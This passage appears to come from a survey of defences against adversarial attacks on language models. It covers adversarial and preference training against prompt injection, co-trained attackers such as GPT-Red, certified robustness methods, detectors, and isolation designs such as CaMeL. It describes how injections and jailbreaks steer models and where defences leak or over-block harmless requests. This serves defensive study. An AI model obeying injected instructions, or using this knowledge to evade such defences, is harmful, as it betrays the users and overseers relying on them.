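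*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents a version called DNE. It mixes each word with its synonyms, using random weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's settings determine whether a mixture lands near a single word or near the average of them all. DNE then adjusts the weights over several steps to increase the model's loss, and trains on the mixture from every step. When a user submits a text, DNE draws several random mixtures for its words and combines the model's predictions. If an attacker has already replaced "film" with "picture", those mixtures come from around "picture", so training has to include synonyms of synonyms as well.

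*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty against mixtures that resemble no single word. Its method, ASCC, subtracts a multiple of the weights' entropy from the quantity the attack maximises. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is 1.10 for three equal weights and 0.11 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the penalty pushes the attack towards real substitutions. In one comparison, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, which suggests that training against points no attacker can reach is less effective.

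A closer fit to the attack requires more knowledge of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, sorted defences by what they assume about the attacker:

- Augmentation needs a particular attack algorithm to generate its examples.
- ASCC and DNE need a list of the synonyms the attacker may use.
- PGD training and FreeLB need neither, although someone has to choose ε.

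Zhou and colleagues based DNE's synonym list on the substitutions in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but a real defender can't count on having the attacker's list. DNE's accuracy under TextFooler was 44.9% when both sides used the same list and 28.7% when Li and colleagues built the defender's list from different word vectors. FreeLB doesn't use a synonym list, and it resisted attacks better when Li and colleagues removed the limit ε.

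### Training language models on known attacks

LLM developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. To make a model robust, they reward responses that resist an attack. The attacks may come from people hired to find weaknesses, from other models or from real use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper that such collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

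To resist prompt injection, a model must learn which text it may take instructions from. StruQ, a method from 2024, uses markers to separate untrusted data from the trusted prompt and fine-tunes the model to follow only the prompt. The markers alone are not enough, because the model must still learn to ignore instructions in the data, and the surrounding software must stop outside text from forging the markers.

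Meta SecAlign builds on this format and trains on pairs of answers. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which takes an instruction with accompanying data and uses a fixed template to insert a second, unrelated instruction at the start or end of the data. If the user's instruction is to write a summary and the inserted one is to write a poem, the summary is the preferred answer and the poem is the rejected one. The undefended model writes both answers in advance, each from a clean input, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

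Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(good | x′) / π₀(good | x′) ] − β log[ π(bad | x′) / π₀(bad | x′) ] )

Here x′ is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the undefended model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the undefended one. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability and the bad one loses it, relative to π₀.

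The anchor is meant to preserve the model's general ability, but Chen and colleagues point out that the undefended model it relies on obeys injections. Their loss, SecPO, computes π₀ on the clean text instead of x′, so the anchor becomes the old model's behaviour without the injection. On each example, this changes the size of the training step but not its direction, and the steps grow where the injection had most swayed the old model. For example, if β is 0.1, the expression inside σ has reached 2 under DPO, and the injection shifted the old model's log-odds towards the bad answer by 20, SecPO's step is about 4.2 times as large as DPO's.

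### Working on internal representations

A defender can also apply the training loss directly to a model's internal vectors. Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a set of harmful texts, a set of harmless texts and a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful texts, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new model's vectors and the copy's, or zero if the similarity is negative. Training therefore turns the new vectors away from the old ones until they are at least at right angles. On harmless texts, the loss is the distance between the two sets of vectors, which preserves ordinary behaviour. If the method works, a model that starts a harmful answer fails to continue it coherently, whatever prompt led to it.

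This procedure is an exception to the rule that a defence contains an attack, because the defender needs examples of the outputs to prevent but doesn't have to search for prompts that cause them. However, the defender must be able to say which outputs are harmful. This is harder for prompt injection, where an action such as sending an email may be right in one task and wrong in another.

Latent adversarial training returns to the min-max objective and its search for a worst-case δ, but adds δ to the hidden states in the middle of the network instead of the embeddings at the start. In a targeted version, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) choose δ to make a particular harmful answer more likely, then train the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Training on hidden states is meant to cover even prompts nobody has thought of, because many different prompts may cause harm through similar internal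 states. As with FreeLB, there may be no input that produces the altered state.

Continuous changes of this kind take much less computation than searching for text, but they don't always help. Chen and colleagues tried altering input embeddings to quickly generate prompt injection attacks for training and did not find it effective.

### Stronger attacks inside the training loop

Chen and colleagues instead searched for injections in ordinary text. For each training example, one LLM proposes eight candidate injections, the latest version of the defended model responds to them, and a second LLM scores how far each response followed the injection. The next round builds on the best candidate. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the defended model trains on the highest-scoring injection. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards.

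Against fixed-template attacks, this defence and Meta SecAlign had similar attack success rates, 1.4% and 1.8%. Against three attacks that search for injections or learn to write them, none of which Chen and colleagues had used in training, the average success rate was 10.5% for this defence and 89.6% for Meta SecAlign. The stronger training attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test attack, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

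Defenders may be able to reuse attacks computed for one model to train another. Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from another developer. The average attack success rate on the larger model was 9.2%, compared with 92.6% for Meta SecAlign. A fixed set of attacks can evidently work if the attacks are strong enough. The saved injections also came from a search against a model that was becoming harder to attack, unlike the offline examples that Ivgi and Berant tested.

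Training a model on strong attacks may not be enough if the attacks are all alike. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, then added its successful injections to a defender's training data. These injections were concentrated on two templates. After training, the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

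He and colleagues then gave the attacker an extra reward for variety. An LLM describes the strategy behind each injection, and the reward is higher when that strategy is harder to explain as a combination of known ones. Over five phases of training with this reward, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack against newly trained defenders fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The trends are opposite, but the final rates differ by only five points, so this is weak evidence of how much the reward helps.

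### Training an attacker and a defender together

Chen and colleagues' method and PGD both start their search afresh for every text, whereas a trained attacker uses what it learned from earlier texts. Since 2025, several groups have trained such an attacker alongside the defender, so that each faces a stronger opponent as the other improves.

Methods that train an attacker and a defender together divide the roles in different ways. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both. This took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender on fixed attacks, in line with a 50% increase in training samples. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models and freezes each while the other trains. It first teaches the attacker to rewrite harmful requests, since an untrained attacker would give the defender little to learn from.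 *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker before joint training begins, to stop the defender from dominating.

The choice of rewards also affects what the defender learns. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker writes whole tasks for a software agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. The defender's reward combines safety with usefulness, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. In principle, the attacker could therefore gain by writing tasks that no agent could complete, which would teach the defender nothing about security. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two sides' aims are not exact opposites and gives each side its own reward.

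GPT-Red is the largest published example. In each round, OpenAI's system picks a task, a defending model and a place where outside text enters, such as a web page or an email. The attacker tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, but nothing if it breaks the rules, for example by editing text that a real attacker could not reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models. The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

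In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues compared this arrangement with two kinds of attacker that did not learn: an LLM that wrote attacks from a prompt, and one that could also test its drafts on the defender. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. However, the learning attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one defender, much as in He and colleagues' experiment. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

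OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. To see how well the training generalised, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the entire field of software engineering from training. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. When GPT-Red made new attacks against it in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

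That last test used the same attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers with a different style. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, but those were written against earlier models. In every case, the attacker could change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, so neither the training nor the tests covered an attacker who controls several sources at once.

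## Defences that certify, repair, filter or isolate

An adversarially trained model that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. Some defences address this with a proof of robustness. Others correct the input before it reaches the model, filter inputs and outputs, or limit the damage a misled model can do. Many of these defences do not change the model's weights.

### Bounding every substitution at once

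A certified defence comes with a proof that no text in a stated perturbation set changes the prediction. Checking the texts one by one is rarely possible. In the experiments in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a typical IMDB film review had about 10³¹ allowed versions. The paper instead uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each number inside the model across all these versions.

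Suppose a simple classifier gives every word a score, adds the scores up and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In a three-word review, the scores for the first word and its synonyms lie in [0.4, 0.9], those for the second in [−0.3, 0.2] and those for the third in [0.1, 0.5]. The lowest possible total is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is above zero, so no choice of synonyms can change the prediction to negative. If each word has eight synonyms, this one sum replaces checking all 9³ = 729 versions of the review.

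For a neural network, the method repeats this kind of calculation at each layer. It starts with the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its synonyms, then carries the box through the network. For a weighted sum, it uses the ends of each interval that give the lowest and highest results. For a product of two intervals, it tries all four combinations of their ends. The text is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label.

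These bounds are never wrong, but they can be too wide to be useful, because the calculation does not track how values depend on each other. If two units both copy a value that lies in [0, 1], the difference between them is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it in [−1, 1]. The next layer starts from this interval and widens it further. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested only shallow networks in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) and expected the bounds to loosen with more layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the bounds grow exponentially with depth and certify nothing.

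Training can keep the intervals narrow. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst loss. This is close to the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that an attack may miss the worst case and so underestimate the worst loss, while the interval bound can only overestimate it. The table shows the results for a convolutional network, an older and fairly shallow design, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model is proven to label correctly under every allowed substitution.

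| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four random variants per text | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

A model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its values in the two columns. These differ by less than a percentage point for the model trained with interval bounds, but by almost 35 points for the one trained on random variants, so a low certified accuracy may only mean that the bounds are loose. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Training with interval bounds reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

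Giving all synonyms the same vector would take less computation, and swapping them would then have no effect. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang and colleagues chose perturbation sets small enough to check in full, so that accuracy under attack could be compared with true worst-case accuracy. They allowed up to three keyboard typos per film-review sentence, which gives at most about 1.4 million versions of a sentence. An adversarially trained model scored 74.9% under the HotFlip attack but only 25.8% when they tried every version. A model trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests, though its clean accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.0% for the adversarially trained model. With up to three synonym swaps, where no sentence had more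 than 5,136 versions, the interval-bound model's advantage on the full check almost disappeared, at 76.5% against 74.6%. Certification seems most useful when an attack can search only a small part of the perturbation set.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies the method to seven architectures, including Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer design behind most LLMs. The paper measures certified accuracy on reviews with up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text attached.

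### Voting over random copies

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for large models without looking inside them. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common label. A small change by an attacker can affect only some of the copies, which limits how many of the labels it can change. The technique comes from image research, where continuous random noise is added to the pixels. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise has no clear meaning for words, so methods for text replace, mask or delete words instead.

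Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace them. Each word has a list of up to 100 related words, and every copy of the text replaces each word with a random choice from its list. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes which list the copies draw from, but the old and new lists overlap. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its synonyms, as a fraction of the list. The attack can then change any label's share of the votes by at most

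Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps, and R is the number of words the attacker may change. Write g(y) for the correct label's share of the votes and g(b) for the runner-up's. The text has a certificate if

g(y) − g(b) − 2Q > 0

Q is doubled because the attack may move votes from one label to the other. For example, suppose the vote is 80% to 20%, and the attacker can change three words, each with an overlap of 95%. Then Q = 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, and the lead of 0.6 exceeds 2Q = 0.285. With ten such words, 2Q would be 0.80 and the certificate would fail. Whole reviews can still pass, because many words add nothing to Q, either because they have no synonyms or because they belong to a small group that shares a single list. The defender estimates the vote shares by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

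On IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT. Undefended BERT had an accuracy of 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. The length of the lists controls the trade-off between certificates and clean accuracy. With a convolutional network, certified accuracy was 65.6% with lists of 20 words and 81.2% with lists of 100, while clean accuracy was about 88% in both cases. Lists of 1,000 words cut clean accuracy to 67.5% and also lowered certified accuracy.

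Like DNE and ASCC, SAFER assumes that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker can use, and its proof covers only those. Ye and colleagues reason from this proof that accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but this holds only if TextFooler uses the same synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do not assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

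Their method, RanMASK, limits only how many words the attacker changes. It hides a fixed share of the words in each copy and lets the copies vote. If a text has h words and k of them stay visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one of d altered words is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate requires

p − βΔ > 0.5

Here p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with the correct label, and β is that share among only the copies of the original text that show at least one position the attacker will change. If the attacker changes five words in a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy, Δ = 0.427. With p and β both at 0.9, the left side is 0.516 and the text passes. If β is instead set to its maximum of 1, the left side is 0.473, and the certificate covers at most four changed words.

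This difference matters because Zeng and colleagues estimate β. They average it over randomly chosen positions, find that the average is close to p, and use p instead. But an attacker picks positions deliberately, and β could be higher at those positions than on average. Certificates that rely on the estimate are therefore somewhat weaker than a proof. Setting β to 1 would be safe for any choice of words.

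With this estimate, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the news items in the AG News dataset against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against changes to two. Certifying the news items required hiding 90% of the words, which gave a clean accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when 40% were hidden. Hiding words reduces accuracy more in sentiment classification, since sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love". Certifying the film-review sentences against changes to two words lowered clean accuracy by about nine points, and with 90% of the words hidden the classifier did no better than chance.

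Later work varies the random change or the task. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at a rate that depends on the text, and its certificates also cover insertions and deletions. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect systems that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (2025) certifies LLMs used as classifiers against a limited number of word changes.

### Certificates for open-ended answers

SmoothLLM applies the same voting to jailbreaks. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If a random copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence works with probability

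Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 0.8 and five copies, this comes to 94.2%. However, the proof calculates α by assuming that the attacker's text always stops working once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. Success rates decayed exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper instead assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and takes the numbers from measurements of known attacks.

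The defender can check SAFER's condition by counting the votes for a given text. SmoothLLM's condition depends on how fragile the attacker's text is, and a new attack may be less fragile than the ones measured. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis to smoothing defences in general, but jailbreaks have no natural set of perturbations for a certificate to cover.

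*BEAVER* (2025) avoids this by instead certifying a language model's output for a single prompt. It explores the possible responses of an open-weight model and computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that the response has a given property, such as being harmless. The guarantee does not cover the same request in other words.

### Repairing the input

A spelling corrector can work with any classifier, though it offers no proof of robustness. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested this defence against an attacker who could swap, drop, add or mistype a letter inside a word. One well-chosen edit cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial training raised it only to 47.0%, because the retrained model did not cope with misspellings of new words. Placing a separate word-recognition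 model in front of BERT raised accuracy to 75.0%. The attacker tried every possible single edit, so 75.0% is the worst case for this small perturbation set.

The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. The recogniser also needs a rule for words it cannot identify. Passing them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary left 6.9% of words wrong, while replacing them with the neutral word "a" left 10.6% wrong. Yet replacing them with "a" protected BERT better, with 75.0% accuracy under attack against 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce for the classifier, which is smaller when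 every unknown word becomes "a".

The repair lowered clean accuracy by two points on film reviews. On paraphrase detection it lowered accuracy by five, because the recogniser changed names that were already right. It also can't help against synonym swaps, since every word in the attacked text is correctly spelled.

### Detectors and guardrails

A detector tries to recognise an attack so that the system can refuse or block it. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort detectors for jailbreaks by what they examine:

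- Input detectors look at the prompt. They may check whether its wording is statistically unusual, or ask another model what the user is trying to achieve.
- Output detectors look at the response. Most classify its content, but some send the model several altered versions of the prompt and raise an alarm if the responses differ too much.
- Internal-state detectors look at the model's activations or gradients, where harmful and harmless prompts often form separate groups. They need access to the weights, so customers of a hosted model can't add one.

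An input detector can intervene before the model does anything, but it may miss a request whose purpose is disguised. An output detector checks what the model wrote, which is too late to stop an email that an agent has already sent.

Detectors come with no guarantee against unfamiliar attacks, and attackers can manipulate one built on a language model. Every extra check adds delay, and detectors also make mistakes on harmless requests, which are usually far more common than attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. It will catch 95 attacks and flag 999 harmless requests. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Hong and colleagues saw this trade-off with a simple output filter that replaced any response containing a listed phrase with a refusal. The filter greatly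 reduced harmful answers but badly damaged ordinary ones.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Isolation uses the surrounding software to limit the harm a model can do, on the assumption that some prompt injections will fool it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

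The strictest of these designs lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service bot built this way could fetch a link to someone's last order, but it couldn't answer questions about the linked page. A looser design has the model fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that manager. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

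Some plans depend on untrusted text, for instance when the recipient's address is in a document. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models for such plans. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

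CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and checks these labels before every tool call. Suppose the user wants to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes, but an outsider has put their own address there. Without the labels, the program would send them the report. The labels show that the address came from an untrusted document and that its owner may not read the report, so the interpreter can stop the email.

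*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reported results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for software agents. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

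These figures come from a strong model, and the design depends on the model's ability to write a working program. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. Related defences have the model write a security policy, which ordinary code then enforces. With one of these, Progent, the policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CapLite instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It allows an action that changes something only if the user's own request states whom or what the action will affect. CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL, but it must also block legitimate tasks like the one with the address in the notes.

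Because isolation relies on ordinary software, researchers can prove properties of it without analysing the neural network. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent system that labels every value and gave a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted results. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, under its assumptions, a simpler rule is enough. The system permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof does not cover an untrustworthy planner, or a model that decides whether to obey an injection by looking at a secret.

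A correct proof protects only what the labels describe. These systems usually treat the user's words as trusted, so an attack that the user pastes in by accident is labelled as trusted too. The CaMeL paper also shows that information can leak indirectly through which steps a program takes. An injection that makes a summary false without triggering a forbidden action breaks no rule. Narisetty and colleagues add that few of these designs have so far been tested against attackers who adapt to the defence.

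## Comparing defences under the same attacks

Researchers usually test their own defences and choose the attacks, the limits on those attacks and often the synonym list. Results can be very different in someone else's experiment. Ye and colleagues certified SAFER on 87.35% of IMDB reviews, but when Li and colleagues ran it against TextFooler on IMDB, its accuracy was 39.5%. Li and colleagues gave the attacker a different synonym list from the defender's, and they averaged SAFER's scores instead of counting its votes. To find out which defence works better, researchers have to run them all under the same conditions.

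### Eleven defences for BERT

Li and colleagues did this in 2021 for defences against word swaps. They trained BERT with ten existing defences and one of their own, both to sort AG News items by topic and to sort IMDB film reviews by sentiment. They then attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a similar greedy attack, TextBugger. Every attacker had to respect four limits:

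- The altered text needed a similarity score of at least 0.84 with the original.
- Each word had at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a film review.
- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words, or 2,200 for an average news item of 44 words.

Without the third limit, some attacks change every word in a sentence if necessary, and no defence could reasonably resist that. Li and colleagues set the second and third limits by loosening each one until BERT's accuracy under attack had almost stopped falling. Genetic and swarm searches did poorly within the query limit, which in effect excluded them, so the results apply only to greedy attacks.

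The table shows accuracy under attack for a selection of the defences. FreeLB++ is the one that Li and colleagues proposed.

| Defence | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation with attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
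| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best under TextFooler on both datasets and lost no clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, RanMASK beat it by almost eight points. FreeLB++ also scored two points below plain FreeLB there, though with 1,000 texts that gap could be chance. A researcher who had tested only with BERT-Attack on AG News would have recommended a different defence.

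Augmentation also did well on the news items, but unlike the other defences it relies on knowing the attack. On the much longer film reviews, it barely improved on undefended BERT under BERT-Attack. Even FreeLB++ got about half of the news items wrong under TextFooler.

### Synonym lists, votes and the size of the search

Some of the differences between published defences came from the set-up rather than the method. Earlier papers had often given DNE, ASCC and SAFER the attacker's synonym list. When Li and colleagues did the same, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. DNE rose similarly, to 44.9%. With the shared list, all three would have beaten RanMASK, which needs no list. Even when the lists were separate, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's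 list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker whose synonyms overlapped less with the defender's might therefore reduce accuracy more than the table shows.

The way a defence combines the classifier's outputs on random copies of a text made an even larger difference. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over all the copies. When they had SAFER count one vote per copy instead, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%.

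Much of that jump probably comes from hiding the scores that TextFooler needs. Suppose a swap lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 95% to 70% on every copy. With averaging, the score falls by 25 points and TextFooler keeps the swap, but with voting, the result stays unanimous, so TextFooler finds no improvement and moves on to another word. RanMASK shows the same effect. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote together, and switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6%. With 90% hidden, accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 47.9%, presumably because the copies disagree more and the attacker can still learn something from the vote shares. Voting may also make a classifier more stable, but tests using an attack that relies on scores can't separate added stability from hidden scores. Li and colleagues therefore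 recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a new defence works.

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the limit ε on how far training may move a text's vectors. Researchers usually set that limit at around 0.01. Raising it to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and removing it gave the same result. Without ε, the number of steps determines how large a region the training covers, because t steps of length α can't move the vectors much further than tα. FreeLB++ takes 30 steps on AG News, the number at which its accuracy under attack peaked. Li and colleagues suggest that with more steps, the altered vectors stop resembling the original text and the model learns from the wrong examples.

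A wider search did not help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 barely changed FreeLB's result, from 43.6% to 42.5%, although ordinary PGD training gained almost 14 points. Taking 30 steps also requires a lot of computation.

### A matched comparison of jailbreak defences

Comparisons of jailbreak defences also depend on the judge, and many more settings can differ between studies. Hong and colleagues therefore describe every experiment by five parts:

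⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

An evaluation can be written as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, where M is the target model, A the attack, D the defence, S the set of requests and J the judge. Each part includes its settings. An attack's settings include the number of queries and any second LLM that helps write the prompts, and a judge's include which text it receives. The benefit of a defence is the attack success rate of ⟨M, A, none, S, J⟩ minus that of ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, with everything except D held fixed.

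The comparison covered 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models. Six were hosted models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and were tested as black boxes. The other five were small open-weight models, and only these could be used for the four attacks and four defences that need access to a model's internals. Including runs with no attack or no defence, there were 1,662 combinations, each tested on the same 100 harmful requests and scored by three judges.

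Hong and colleagues tried 300 requests on a range of models without any attack, then kept the 50 that the models answered most readily and the 50 they answered least readily. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing methods, but don't estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general. All the attacks used a single exchange with the target, so the study doesn't cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

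### When an attack makes a model safer

Some attacks prevented harmful answers that the models would otherwise have given. The table breaks down the average results of the 16 black-box attacks against undefended models, as shares of all requests.

| Outcome | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Safe answer that the attack made harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
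| Harmful answer that the attack suppressed | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

Apart from rounding, the last row equals the first plus the second minus the third. On Ministral-8B, one of the open-weight models, attacks reduced the share of harmful answers from 55.2% to 24.8% on average. Reporting only the 24.8% would make the model look fairly robust, although it gave harmful answers to most of the plain requests.

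Hong and colleagues attribute the suppression largely to models failing the rewritten task. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or split it into pieces, and a small model may not be able to reconstruct it. On the open-weight models, suppression was highest for those kinds of attack. Of four examples in the paper, two ended in an empty response, and in another the model worked out the disguised word but went no further. The fourth was an explicit refusal, so not every case was a failure of understanding, and Hong and colleagues don't count how many were.

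The gap between 20.3% and 4.2% is partly due to the open-weight models giving more harmful answers without an attack, which left more to suppress. The attacks suppressed about 56% of the open-weight models' harmful answers and 41% of the hosted models'. The figures in the second row are nearly identical even though attacks turned about 33% of the open-weight models' safe answers into harmful ones, compared with 23% for the hosted models, because the open-weight models gave fewer safe answers to begin with.

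Averages over attacks can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to an average of 4.7% of requests under attack, but to 41.8% under one automated search. Rankings of attack families were also fragile, and two of them reversed when Hong and colleagues left out a single method. One attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%, depending on which LLM helped write the prompts. The most effective was Vicuna-13B, an older model that never refused the task.

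### Defences that backfire or block ordinary work

A defence backfires when an answer that was safe without it becomes harmful with it. Hong and colleagues measured backfiring as well as usefulness on harmless tasks. The table gives their results for the five open-weight models, which could run all nine defences. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on about 38% of requests. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

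| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Backfire | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks responses by their wording | 2.5% | 0.6% | −34.0 | −32.5 |
| PrimeGuard | Routes prompts by apparent intent and risk | 6.9% | 2.4% | −4.0 | −9.9 |
| Input filter | Blocks prompts by their wording | 7.4% | 1.3% | −55.2 | −45.6 |
| Back-translation | Reconstructs the prompt from the response | 10.3% | 2.7% | −58.7 | −39.2 |
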